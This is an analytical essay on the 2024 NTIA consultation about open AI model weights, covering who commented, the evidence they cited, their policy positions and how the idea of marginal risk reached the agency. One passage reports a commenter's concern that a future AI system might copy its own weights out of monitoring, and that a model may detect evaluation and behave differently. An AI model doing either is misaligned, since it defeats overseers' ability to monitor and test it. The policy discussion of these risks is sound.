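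Several non-profits that sold nothing also made recommendations connected to their own work. MLCommons, which develops safety benchmarks, recommended standardised benchmarks. The Partnership on AI, whose members include large AI developers, had written voluntary guidance on releasing models and recommended voluntary frameworks. The Open Source Initiative was drafting a definition of open-source AI and urged NTIA to take that work into account. Their advice may have been excellent, but counting all non-profits as disinterested would overlook these connections.

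Civil liberties and consumer groups formed another large part of the organised response. They included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Access Now, the Open Technology Institute (2024) and Public Knowledge, which filed *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024). These groups worry about the power of a few large companies, and they benefit when outsiders can test AI systems for bias or errors. But the people they defend could be victims of fraud or harassment carried out with open models, so their interests were mixed.

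Think tanks that are generally sceptical of regulation also filed comments. Chilson and Whitehair (2024) wrote *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. Stout (2024) wrote *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* for that centre, which wanted firm evidence of harm before any intervention. Withers (2024) wrote *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* for the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, and discussed how quickly open models were likely to follow closed ones.

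AI safety organisations had the most to lose from government inaction, because some of them consider the release of very capable weights a serious and irreversible danger. The clearest example among the 31 entries in the Open Source Initiative's annotated list of filers is The Future Society, which wanted risk categories and thresholds. Even this group worried that very strict rules would leave the market to a few companies. The list cannot establish how many safety groups filed, because the Open Source Initiative campaigns for open source and included only a selection of "compelling responses".

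### Who was missing

Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, told Axios (2024) that the agency had received comments "from across the spectrum of interests". This is a fair description of the organisations that commented, which included companies with opposing business models, civil liberties groups and at least some critics of unrestricted release. It is much less convincing as a description of the public, because Aaronson found that most people who commented under their own names had a direct stake in the subject, and that very few consumers or others with an indirect stake took part.

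Aaronson cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that people spend their limited time on the few issues they care about most. A start-up whose product runs on Llama has a good reason to spend a week on a comment, while someone who may one day lose money to a scammer using an open model has almost no reason to and probably doesn't know the consultation exists. Most consultations have this imbalance, but NTIA's publicity did little to correct it. Davidson announced the project at the Center for Democracy & Technology in December 2023 and spoke about it at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign policy think tank, six days before the deadline. Both audiences already follow technology policy for work. Aaronson found no other outreach, although she acknowledges that NTIA may have done some that left no public record.

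Richards (2024), commenting for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that the thirty-day comment period was too short. A small charity with no AI specialist would have had more difficulty responding in that time than the Chamber, which is one of the largest lobbying organisations in Washington.

Aaronson counted no federal, state, local or foreign government bodies among the commenters. Officials have other ways of reaching each other, and Biden had ordered the Department of Commerce to consult the Secretary of State, so NTIA may still have heard from them. But readers of the docket cannot see what the police, public hospitals or state regulators thought. A few government bodies did send submissions to Australia's consultation.

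Military suppliers and buyers may be another gap in the comments. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written for CSIS, Dahlgren (2024) said that an assessment of the effects on the defence industry was "conspicuously missing" from the wider discussion. People argued about national security, but seldom about whether, for example, the Pentagon could switch contractors more easily if its systems ran on open models. Dahlgren did not count comments in this docket.

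### The docket and the opinion poll

Most commenters, especially individuals, supported open models, though many also mentioned risks. The newsletter Hyperdimensional reported this support soon after the deadline in a post titled *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*. A few months earlier, in 2023, an online YouGov poll of the general public had found more opposition than support. Of the 1,128 people asked about open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23 per cent were in favour, 47 per cent were against and 30 per cent did not know.

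The wording, which Aaronson reproduces, probably explains part of the difference. Respondents first read that a model is open-source when its developer has published the code behind it, which lets other people run and modify the model. They then read the arguments on each side. Supporters say openness "democratizes AI" and spreads its power and benefits "among the masses" instead of leaving them with a few entities. Opponents say the models are becoming dangerous, that "bad actors" could use them to build biological weapons or spread propaganda, and that powerful models must be controlled. Respondents were then asked, "Should we open-source powerful AI models?"

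Biological weapons are much more vivid than democratisation, so anyone who had never thought about the subject would probably remember them. The wording also omits marginal risk, since it does not mention that people can misuse closed models too. It offers no middle course, such as releasing models but monitoring them, and it defines the subject loosely, in terms of code instead of weights. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute published the results and headlined them as a finding that voters opposed open-sourcing AI models, but 30 per cent had no opinion even after reading arguments for both sides.

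Despite these faults, the poll reached people who would never have written to NTIA, whereas the docket's commenters selected themselves. Suppose that the poll measured opinion correctly and that four out of five individual comments with a clear position favoured openness (an invented figure, since nobody has published an exact count). Supporters would then have had to be about eight times as likely as opponents to comment. Only 241 individuals commented in a country of over 330 million people, so a few enthusiastic programming forums could easily have produced such a difference.

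The poll therefore gives no reason to think that NTIA misread its comments, but it undermines any claim that the comments represented what Americans wanted. Neither the poll nor the comments were an adequate basis for following public opinion, but NTIA's main task was to assess risks and benefits, and for that the evidence in the comments matters more than the number of supporters.

### How much evidence different commenters cite

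In November 2026 Tran and colleagues published the most detailed study so far of the sources cited in comments to American AI regulators. They searched the Federal Register for AI-related notices, found 208 results and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. Filtering left 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract the citations and help classify them, and checked samples by hand.

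Long comments naturally contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model that compares commenters at equal length. It also allows for the fact that the same organisation may comment repeatedly and that some dockets invite more citations than others. By their estimate, a business comment of typical length has about four citations. Their ratios then imply the following numbers for other commenters:

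| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length | Implied citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four rows are not statistically significant, so they do not show that universities did better than civil society groups. The gap between businesses and all four is significant.

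In the same model, a comment twice as long as another has about 2.4 times as many citations, which is also the ratio between a university's comment and a business's. A company that can pay for a forty-page comment may therefore give an agency more sources than a professor who writes ten pages, even though the company cites fewer per page.

Commenters also cite different kinds of sources. Businesses rely mainly on websites, and universities cite research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cite legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms and government documents at more than twice the rate, but they do not cite significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their experience while their associations make the legal and regulatory case. If so, a company that files both directly and through an association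 gets both kinds of argument into the record.

Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, made up 41.9 per cent of the citations to research articles. The raw share was highest among civil society groups and lowest among trade associations, but the differences disappeared once the researchers allowed for variation between organisations. Heavy use of preprints is to be expected in a field where a paper can be out of date by the time a journal prints it, but agency staff often have to judge the quality of a study themselves as a result. Reviewed versions of 43.5 per cent of the cited preprints appeared later, and that share will probably rise because some of the papers are recent.

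Slightly more than half of the 779 commenters in Tran and colleagues' analysis cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them produced 54.8 per cent of all the self-citations. The analysis counted a self-citation when a source came from the commenter's own website or had an author from the same organisation. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Self-citation can be reasonable, since the people who know most about a subject have often written about it. But an agency that sees the same finding cited in many places may overestimate how much independent support the finding has.

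The study found little sign in public comments of the "information capture" that Wagner described, because businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Tran and colleagues go further and describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before policymakers, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it. This claim is harder to accept, because a campaign group can cite fifty papers that all support the same conclusion. The data record how many sources a comment cites and of what kind, but not which policies it recommends or whether it cites studies that count against its own position.

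A comment with few citations can also contain useful evidence. The study describes a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials in which respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. A company can report its own test results or costs without citing anything, and an agency may have no other way to get that information.

### Whether these findings apply to NTIA's docket

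Tran and colleagues do not list their 40 dockets, even in the appendix. NTIA's consultation is probably among them, because it seems to fit their selection rules. The search terms included "Open Weight Model" and "Open Model Weights", the notice was entirely about AI, and the consultation led to a report. However, one statistical table in the appendix gives the number of dockets as 26, without explanation, so some selected dockets may have been dropped from the analysis. The results are also averages across many consultations, and the pattern in a single docket could differ.

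The researchers began with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, 8,327 of them written by individuals. They also removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns, files without readable text and any attachment after the first. The length limit makes sense in a study of citations, since a paragraph typed into a web form rarely has footnotes. But the remaining sample differs greatly from the public that wrote in. Businesses are its largest group, with 709 comments, or 27 per cent. In Aaronson's count of NTIA's docket, they filed 9 per cent.

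If the same filter removed every individual from NTIA's docket, firms' share of the comments would rise from 9 to 35 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because some individuals wrote at length. The filter probably doesn't distort the comparison between firms and universities, as few of either would send less than two pages. The study's findings about individuals apply only to the minority who wrote long comments, and they leave out whatever the others offered in place of citations, such as an artist's account of losing work.

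### The sources in a few of the comments

Meta's comment illustrates these categories. Of its first twenty footnotes, six cite Meta's own pages, such as its newsroom and the licence terms for Llama 2. Four cite news articles or commercial websites, four cite research, two cite blog posts by other organisations, and two repeat an earlier source. The remaining two cite a Justice Department press release about the theft of trade secrets from Google and a comment Hugging Face had sent to a different agency.

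The evidence varies in quality as much as in type. Meta wrote that Llama 2 outperformed GPT-3 on many benchmarks to show that open models were catching up with closed ones, and cited the website of the Prompt Engineering & AI Institute. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 a year before Meta filed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the current gap between open and closed models, which was NTIA's concern. Meta's discussion of marginal risk is far better supported. It relies on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which appeared on 27 February 2024, the day after NTIA's notice was published in the Federal Register. Within a month of the paper's release, Meta had used its framework to organise its case.

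Meta also recommended the Partnership on AI's guidance on releasing models, and supported it by quoting praise for the partnership's leadership from Joelle Pineau, who was both Meta's vice president for AI research and vice-chair of the partnership's board. Tran and colleagues' method would probably not count this as a self-citation because the footnote links to the partnership's website, so their figures may understate how often organisations rely on work they helped produce.

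The US Chamber of Commerce did something similar more openly when Richards cited its own September 2023 report on how technology affects small businesses. Stability AI attached an annex on the economic impact of open models in the United States and thanked a named person for helping collect the data. Interested parties produced both pieces of evidence, so NTIA had reason to check them carefully, but new economic data may have been more useful to the agency than another citation to a paper it had already read.

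The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, used tax law to answer NTIA's question about what "widely available" should mean. American charities must give people copies of their tax returns on request unless they have already made the documents "widely available", and a federal regulation sets out what this requires. The centre cited the regulation and a page from the tax authority, and argued that a model should count as widely available even if users have to request access, provided that approval is automatic. Few others would have thought to use this source.

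## What the commenters asked the government to do

Most commenters wanted developers to remain free to publish weights, but they disagreed about which rules should apply to AI instead. A few asked the government to keep the most capable models off the internet. Hardly anyone objected to the models that people could already download. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on keeping humans in control of advanced AI, made one of the strictest proposals in the docket in its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024). Yet the institute thought that existing systems probably could not cause a catastrophe, and it counted their value to outside researchers as a reason to make them more open. Commenters argued mainly about future models and about how much evidence the government needs before it acts.

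### No restrictions on publishing weights

The largest coalition made the vaguest request. Nearly 50 organisations and academics signed *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a joint letter from Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, according to Mozilla (2024). The signatories asked the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether and how to regulate the publication of open models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*. They also wanted agencies that deal with competition, civil rights and scientific research to review the policy, so that security agencies would not decide it alone. The signatories included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge and Engine, which represents start-ups, according to a news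 item on the website of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation. Public Knowledge wanted a new AI regulator and R Street preferred voluntary cooperation, so a plea for caution may have been the most they could agree on. The ACLU (2024) and its partners also urged NTIA to preserve open AI to protect civil rights.

In the Center for Data Innovation's comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, Castro (2024) asked the government to impose no restrictions on open models and to defend them abroad. He argued that weights are a form of data and that the United States has long supported the free movement of data across borders.

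Castro's main argument comes from the history of encryption. In the early 1990s, American law restricted the export of strong encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages. Its keys were at least 128 bits long, far stronger than exporters could legally send abroad. The government investigated Zimmermann and eventually dropped the case. Castro concludes that the controls were impractical, because they did not keep encryption from criminals, and counterproductive, because they left American users and businesses less secure. Chilson and Whitehair, writing for the Abundance Institute, add that the government classed encryption software as a munition until 1996, when President Clinton took commercial products off the munitions list.

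Encryption differs from model weights in ways that weaken the comparison. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so most people became safer as it spread, but a model that helped someone design a pathogen would do little to protect others from it. Limits on weights could also hold for longer than limits on encryption, at least until a foreign developer with a similar budget published its own weights, because training a leading AI model was already very expensive in 2024, while a skilled programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics.

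Chilson and Whitehair also argued that the Constitution protects the publication of weights. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), a federal court in California held that encryption source code is protected speech. The judge compared code to the paper roll that operates a player piano, which instructs a machine but is still music. Weights also instruct a machine, so Chilson and Whitehair considered publishing them an exercise of free speech, and thought that hosting models or using them to write may be one too. They thought courts should be especially strict with any rule that made developers train models to answer in ways the government prefers.

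The free speech argument was a useful addition to the record because NTIA had not asked about the subject. But a single trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and nobody writes weights the way a programmer writes code. Even if judges accepted the comparison, the government can restrict speech with a strong enough reason and a narrow enough rule. The argument therefore makes a broad ban on open weights legally risky, while a limit on models that demonstrably help people build weapons would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not mention this problem, though its proposal faces it most directly.

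Several commenters expected restrictions to entrench the largest companies. Stout (2024), for the International Center for Law & Economics, cited economic research on how firms can profit by raising their rivals' costs, for instance by lobbying for rules that smaller competitors cannot easily afford to follow. Garcia and colleagues, for Public Knowledge, pointed to a 1956 antitrust settlement that made the Bell telephone companies license their existing patents for free. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents. Innovation then increased, mostly among small and young companies. However, the research they cite found that free licences did not help in markets where the dominant firm had other ways to shut out competitors. AI may be one of those markets. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, supported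 openness but conceded that open models could not easily reduce a few companies' control of computing power and specialised chips.

Chilson and Whitehair, Garcia and colleagues, Trivedi and Meysenburg, Hugging Face and the joint letter all cite a Harvard Business School working paper that values open-source software at more than $8 trillion. That is only one study, and it concerns ordinary software. Hugging Face compared the $8.8 trillion with the roughly $4 billion it cost to write the software and concluded that investment in open technology returns more than a thousand times its cost. This may be true of open-source software as a whole, but it is weak evidence of what the economy would lose if developers withheld a handful of very capable models.

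The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for less. It asked NTIA to rely on "sound science" and marginal risk, as did Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024). It also asked the agency to keep the executive order's definition of a dual-use model, so that the inquiry would not extend to smaller developers. NTIA had already denied the Chamber's request for 60 more days to comment.

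Meta asked the government to support open-source AI in international bodies, presenting openness as a foreign policy tool for making American technology the world's standard. It added that federal departments were already building tools on Llama 2. According to the Open Source Initiative's summaries, Databricks wanted open weights to be legal "even at the frontier level", and EleutherAI said restrictions would be costly and bring little benefit. The Reason Foundation stated its request in the title *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024).

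### The same rules for open and closed models

Many opponents of limits on publishing model weights still wanted rules for AI. Chilson and Whitehair wanted the law to punish people who cause harm with a model, whether it is open or closed. They compared models to electricity. Bad wiring can burn down a house, and the law deals with this through electricians' licences, product recalls and lawsuits, without limiting what power stations produce. Similarly, a lender that uses a model to discriminate against racial minorities already breaks the law. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, so anyone regulating the models themselves has to guess, while a lending regulator can look at what lenders did.

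This works well for most everyday harms. But the publisher of a model cannot cut off a dangerous user the way a power company can disconnect a customer. Punishment also deters only people the courts can reach, which excludes foreign government hackers. And it is adequate only if society can bear the first offence, which rules out an engineered pandemic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that developers should not be free to impose extreme risks on people who never agreed to them.

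Stout wanted regulators to address "actual harms" and leave speculative ones alone. He proposed strict reviews for high-risk uses, such as those by the police or armed forces, and light guidelines for search engines and chatbots. He also warned that one of the order's three examples of danger, a model evading human control through deception, was worded loosely enough to cover almost any general-purpose system.

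Stout argued that developers will correct mistakes without being told to, and cited Google's response when Gemini produced historically false pictures, including nineteenth-century US senators who were women. The pictures damaged Google's reputation and market value, and the company quickly switched the feature off. It could do so only because Gemini was a closed model. The example therefore supports Stout's faith in commercial incentives but undermines his claim that neither open nor closed release is inherently more dangerous.

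Garcia and colleagues wanted the owners of closed models to have extra duties, because outsiders cannot inspect those models. They proposed that existing regulators handle harms in their own sectors and that a new expert body monitor AI as a whole. Hobbyists would face lighter rules than large companies, and developers of open models could gain some protection from lawsuits by having them tested and certified. Garcia and colleagues also questioned the term "dual-use". They argued that a system built to repair security flaws in software is dual-use in a strict sense, because the same skill can exploit the flaws, and its developers will know this. Most large models, in their view, are dangerous only in the way a computer is, because they can do so many things. They feared that attempts to block only the bad uses would lead to surveillance of users.

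Trivedi and Meysenburg asked for common requirements for all models, from open to closed, because they considered any line between the two arbitrary. Their own chart illustrates the difficulty of drawing one, since it lists Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as having unpublished weights, although xAI had released the weights of Grok-1 ten days before they filed.

Although its business depends on open models, Hugging Face asked for some regulation. It recommended strong transparency requirements for every commercial product, and closer scrutiny, including security audits, of models that run on very large amounts of cloud computing. Companies would begin by reporting voluntarily which tests they had run. These proposals would have burdened the big providers of closed models most, which suited Hugging Face commercially. Some trade associations also asked for rules proportionate to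 risk. SIIA differed slightly from the others because it wanted the degree and type of openness to count as one factor in the risk.

### Leaving the decision to developers

OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that the country needed both open and closed models, and described how it had chosen between them. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the full weights after it saw no significant misuse. In 2020 it offered the more capable GPT-3 only through an API, partly to earn money and partly so it could change or withdraw access if people used the model to do harm.

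OpenAI's best evidence was a recent case in which it and Microsoft found hackers working for foreign governments who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to assist in cyberattacks, and disrupted their operations. This would have been impossible if the weights had been public. Trivedi and Meysenburg cited Microsoft's report on the same hackers to show that America's adversaries were already misusing closed models. Both observations are correct, since closed weights did not stop the misuse but did allow OpenAI to notice it and cut off access. OpenAI did not say how much damage this prevented, and the hackers could have switched to another model.

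OpenAI mainly wanted the government to help with the science of testing. It thought that developers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model should assess whether it could cause a catastrophe, and reduce any high risk before releasing it, whether or not they publish its weights. If they plan to publish the weights, they should also test what a hostile user could achieve by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI did not ask for any of this to be a legal duty. It thought developers of cheaper models should be exempt, because the assessment could use up much of a small budget and those models were unlikely to be so dangerous. OpenAI offered its own Preparedness Framework as an example. Under the framework, it grades each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons, and it promised not to deploy a model graded above medium.

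The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that such frameworks were reliable enough for this purpose. It wanted developers to show that their tests reveal everything a model can do, that the test tasks measure the dangerous abilities, and that the list of those abilities is complete. It considered current answers largely guesswork and feared that competition would tempt companies to neglect safety. This is a serious objection to relying on developers' promises, although a government agency using the same tests in 2024 would also have had to guess.

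Google and Microsoft are harder to classify because each company's request is compatible with either leaving the decision to developers or giving it to a regulator. According to the Open Source Initiative, Google asked for a rigorous assessment of benefits and risks, and Microsoft wanted the government to consult open-source communities and adjust its policies to "risks of concern".

### Limits on the most capable models

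The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommends that the government get better at forecasting when developers will build highly capable AI, and that it prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Future Society wanted the government to define categories such as "unacceptable-risk" and attach measures to each. The Open Source Initiative's list of comments omits the Center for AI Policy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so readers who relied on it would have underestimated the support for limits.

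The institute proposed that developers should publish weights only when they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. It gave three main reasons:

- Nobody can recall published weights, and a model that seems harmless may become dangerous later, when users discover better ways of prompting, fine-tuning or combining it with other software.
- Publication removes the monitoring and safety training on which developers rely, so a model that is safe behind an API may be unsafe in public.
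- A future system might copy its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor it. Major developers may learn to prevent this, but if the weights were public, careless users would be running the same system without their precautions.

The third danger was hypothetical, and the institute acknowledged that current models probably lacked the ability. It also said the ability was hard to test for, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently. The institute said Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had just given a "striking early example" of noticing that it was being evaluated.

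The institute wrote that developers had no reliable way to rule out dangerous abilities, even after training. If so, no developer of a very capable model could have good reason to be confident that publishing it would be harmless, and the proposed rule would amount to a ban on publishing such models until the science improves. To partly address this, the institute asked the government to fund controlled access that would let researchers study the models without holding copies of the weights, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that provides computing power. It also saw promise in research on "self-destructing" models, which resist fine-tuning for harmful tasks, but these would not make a model safe if it already had the harmful ability.

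A limit on "the most capable" models also requires a measure of capability, and here opponents and supporters of limits partly agreed. Castro, the Chamber, Hugging Face, and Trivedi and Meysenburg all criticised the use of computing power as a measure of risk. Trivedi and Meysenburg pointed out that malicious developers could stay just under any fixed threshold. The institute thought the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was adequate for the moment but would soon be too high, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. On that estimate, after *t* months a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model with

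10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2<sup>*t*/8</sup> operations.

This comes to about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years and 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> after four. The institute therefore wanted a regulator with the power and duty to lower the threshold quickly, based on forecasts. Such a regulator would have to regulate more and more developers, including ones with modest budgets, which the commenters who worried about competition wanted to avoid.

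Withers, of the Center for a New American Security, suggested that as long as America leads, the government could encourage companies to publish models roughly equal to China's best, or slightly better, and discourage them from publishing anything more advanced. Chinese developers might then rely on American models instead of improving their own. He called this "potentially attractive" but did not make it a firm demand.

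### Should the government wait for evidence of harm?

Stout mentioned a rule from American negligence law, the Hand formula, which is useful for locating this disagreement. A precaution is worth taking if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. For open weights, *B* would be the benefits lost through a restriction, and *P* the amount by which the restriction lowers the probability of a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a restriction costs $10 billion in lost benefits and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. The restriction is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody in the docket could have estimated a probability that precisely.

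Commenters who demanded evidence first were in effect treating *P* as zero until someone showed otherwise. This is reasonable for harms that begin small and give warning, such as biased lending, but not for a harm that could be enormous the first time it happens, especially since the government can permit publication later but cannot reverse it. The institute, however, assumed an *L* so large that it would justify almost any precaution, and it never estimated *B*. OpenAI's statement that it could neither rule out catastrophic risks nor be certain that they were imminent probably best matched the evidence of the time.

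Commenters also disagreed about whether a larger model might suddenly acquire a dangerous ability. The institute wrote that abilities are known to emerge unexpectedly as models grow. Castro cited a 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, as evidence that such surprises were less likely than people had thought. Hugging Face cited the same paper to show that the choice of measurement affects whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. If progress is smooth, regulators can safely wait longer, provided that they measure the right abilities.

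One harm was already occurring. Trivedi and Meysenburg accepted that open image generators based on Stable Diffusion were contributing to the spread of computer-generated sexual images of children, and said that no decisive solution existed. Hugging Face named sexual images made without the subject's consent as the most serious and pressing risk of the new models. It also noted that the models of greatest concern fell "well below" the proposed thresholds for dual-use models. Limits on the most capable models would therefore not have addressed the best-documented harm, and an agency that took the demand for evidence seriously would have started with small image generators.

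### Does publication help defenders or attackers?

Supporters of openness cited experience with open-source software, where outsiders find flaws and programmers repair them. Trivedi and Meysenburg noted that even the Defense Department uses open-source components in its weapons systems. Hugging Face pointed out that researchers had used Llama 2 to develop a technique for stealing part of a closed model through its API, which exposed the weakness before criminals could exploit it widely. MLCommons wanted developers to keep the right to publish weights because it needed open models to develop safety benchmarks.

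Withers replied that the comparison with software fails for two reasons. People cannot read weights as they read code, so access to them reveals much less about flaws. The danger of a powerful model also comes largely from what its user chooses to do with it, and no repair will prevent misuse if the user can remove the safeguards. He was particularly concerned about governments that hold secret collections of hacking tools and could use them to fine-tune a published model.

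Hugging Face argued that an API is only safer if its protections work. It said open weights can be riskier than an API when the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning the API does not offer, software can easily recognise the malicious output, and simple tricks do not defeat the safeguards. This test is useful because people can check each condition. In 2024 simple tricks often did defeat the safeguards, but closed models' safeguards can improve, which could make the comparison less favourable to open weights.

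OpenAI proposed different defences for different kinds of attack. In cybersecurity, a model that finds flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and OpenAI suggested giving the operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could fix flaws before a wider release. Against biological attacks, it thought the best defences might not involve AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks sooner. Those defences would take years to build, while a published model would help an attacker immediately.

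### Would American limits matter if other countries publish?

Castro argued that the United States could do little about models released abroad. If it restricted its own developers, China and others would fill the gap, some companies would leave, and the country would have less influence over the models everyone used. Trivedi and Meysenburg added that hostile governments could train their own models and would be wary of American ones, which might contain hidden security flaws. Hugging Face agreed that governments would probably prefer to build their own.

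Withers had evidence to the contrary. Leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed about as well. Published weights could also undo American export controls on advanced chips, because a Chinese company could download a model that it lacked the chips to train. The Llama example concerns design more than weights, and Withers acknowledged that ideas about how to build a model can matter for longer than the weights themselves. A rule that covered only weights would not have stopped Chinese laboratories from learning from a detailed technical paper.

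Neither side showed that limits would be pointless or decisive, because the effect depends on timing. If foreign developers publish an equally capable model a year after an American company would have, an American limit delays the release of such a model by a year. That delay could help a great deal if people use it to repair software and improve DNA screening, and very little otherwise. OpenAI expected today's most advanced abilities to spread widely eventually, so it wanted investment in defences whatever developers decided.

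Commenters overestimated how long open models would take to match closed ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute noted that Mixtral 8x7B had roughly matched GPT-3.5 after 21 months and inferred a lag of about two years. Withers thought the lag might grow, because training would soon cost over $1 billion and companies were becoming more secretive. The *International AI Safety Report* later put the lag at under a year. This weakens the case for a limit that only the United States enforces, because it would gain less time than its supporters expected. It also leaves the government less time to wait for evidence before dangerous abilities appear in models that anyone can download.

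The table places each filer by its main request, although several also supported requests in other rows.

| Position | Request | Main argument | Filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions on publishing | Leave publication free, or require strong evidence before limiting it | Controls fail, as with encryption; they may violate free speech and favour large or foreign companies | Castro for the Center for Data Innovation; Chilson and Whitehair for the Abundance Institute; U.S. Chamber of Commerce; Meta; Reason Foundation; Databricks; EleutherAI; signatories of the joint letter, including Engine |
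| Same rules for open and closed models | Regulate uses, harms or risks, with common standards of transparency | Harm depends mostly on how people use a model, and no clear line separates open from closed | Hugging Face; Stout for the International Center for Law & Economics; Trivedi and Meysenburg for the Open Technology Institute; Garcia and colleagues for Public Knowledge, who wanted extra duties for closed models |
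| Developers decide | Expect developers of the costliest models to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and support better testing | Developers can match the form of release to the risk, and closed weights let them stop misuse | OpenAI |
| Limits on the most capable models | Keep high-risk weights from wide release | Publication is irreversible, and the first serious harm could be catastrophic | Center for AI Policy; Machine Intelligence Research Institute; The Future Society, which asked for risk categories and thresholds; Withers for the Center for a New American Security, as an option |

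## Influence before and outside the comment file

Marginal risk, the best-known idea that NTIA's report shares with the comments, reached the agency before the comments did. An NTIA official discussed it in public on 13 December 2023, fifteen weeks before the comment deadline. The Stanford and Princeton researchers who promoted the idea may well have influenced NTIA. If they did, it was probably through a policy brief and public events, before they filed their comment.

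### How marginal risk reached NTIA

In September 2023, research centres at Princeton and Stanford held a workshop on open models. Some members of Congress had asked Meta to explain why it had released the weights of its LLaMA model, which they considered dangerous, according to Stanford CRFM's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (2023). The organisers turned the lessons of the workshop into a policy brief, as they explained in AI Snake Oil's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*

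In the brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that marginal risk was the critical question and that the evidence of it was "quite limited". For example, some studies had found that language models would give out dangerous information about biological weapons, but had not acknowledged that Wikipedia and the National Academies of Sciences had published the same information. An attacker would still need laboratory equipment and years of experience. The brief mentions the report that Biden had ordered from NTIA, so Bommasani and colleagues knew that the agency was likely to read it.

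The brief was published on the day NTIA launched its consultation at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). Sayash Kapoor, a co-author, was on the panel, and another panellist recommended the brief to the audience. According to the rough transcript, CDT's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2023), Elizabeth Seger of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was the first panellist to speak of marginal risk, and Kapoor then used the term too. Kevin Li, the NTIA official who was moderating, asked whether the right baseline was the best closed models or Wikipedia and Google. Li may have prepared this question, or he may have picked up the term from the panel a few minutes earlier. Either way, NTIA had the idea before the comments came in.

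In its February notice in the Federal Register, NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and with those of "other types of software systems and information resources". This was the same comparison, although NTIA did not use the word "marginal". It also cited the December brief twice, once on the value of outside scrutiny and once on degrees of openness, so its staff had used the brief when they wrote the questions.

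Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) published the full method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* the day after the notice. On 21 March, Davidson, the head of NTIA, said at CSIS, the foreign policy think tank, that NTIA had "already learned" the importance of focusing on "marginal or differential" risks and benefits (transcript in CSIS, *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy*, 2024). In their comment, dated 27 March and published by Stanford HAI (2024), the researchers asked NTIA to "foreground" marginal risk, which Davidson had done six days earlier.

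The comment also resembles the report's conclusion. The researchers told NTIA that there was too little evidence for a decisive recommendation, and NTIA decided in July that the evidence did not settle the matter either way. But the researchers had already made much the same judgement in December. The comment also asked that agencies consider marginal risk when they buy AI systems. That request does seem to have originated in the comment, but it is missing from the recommendations in the report's summary. The comment is therefore very weak evidence of influence on this subject, though the brief is a plausible source.

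### The same people in several places

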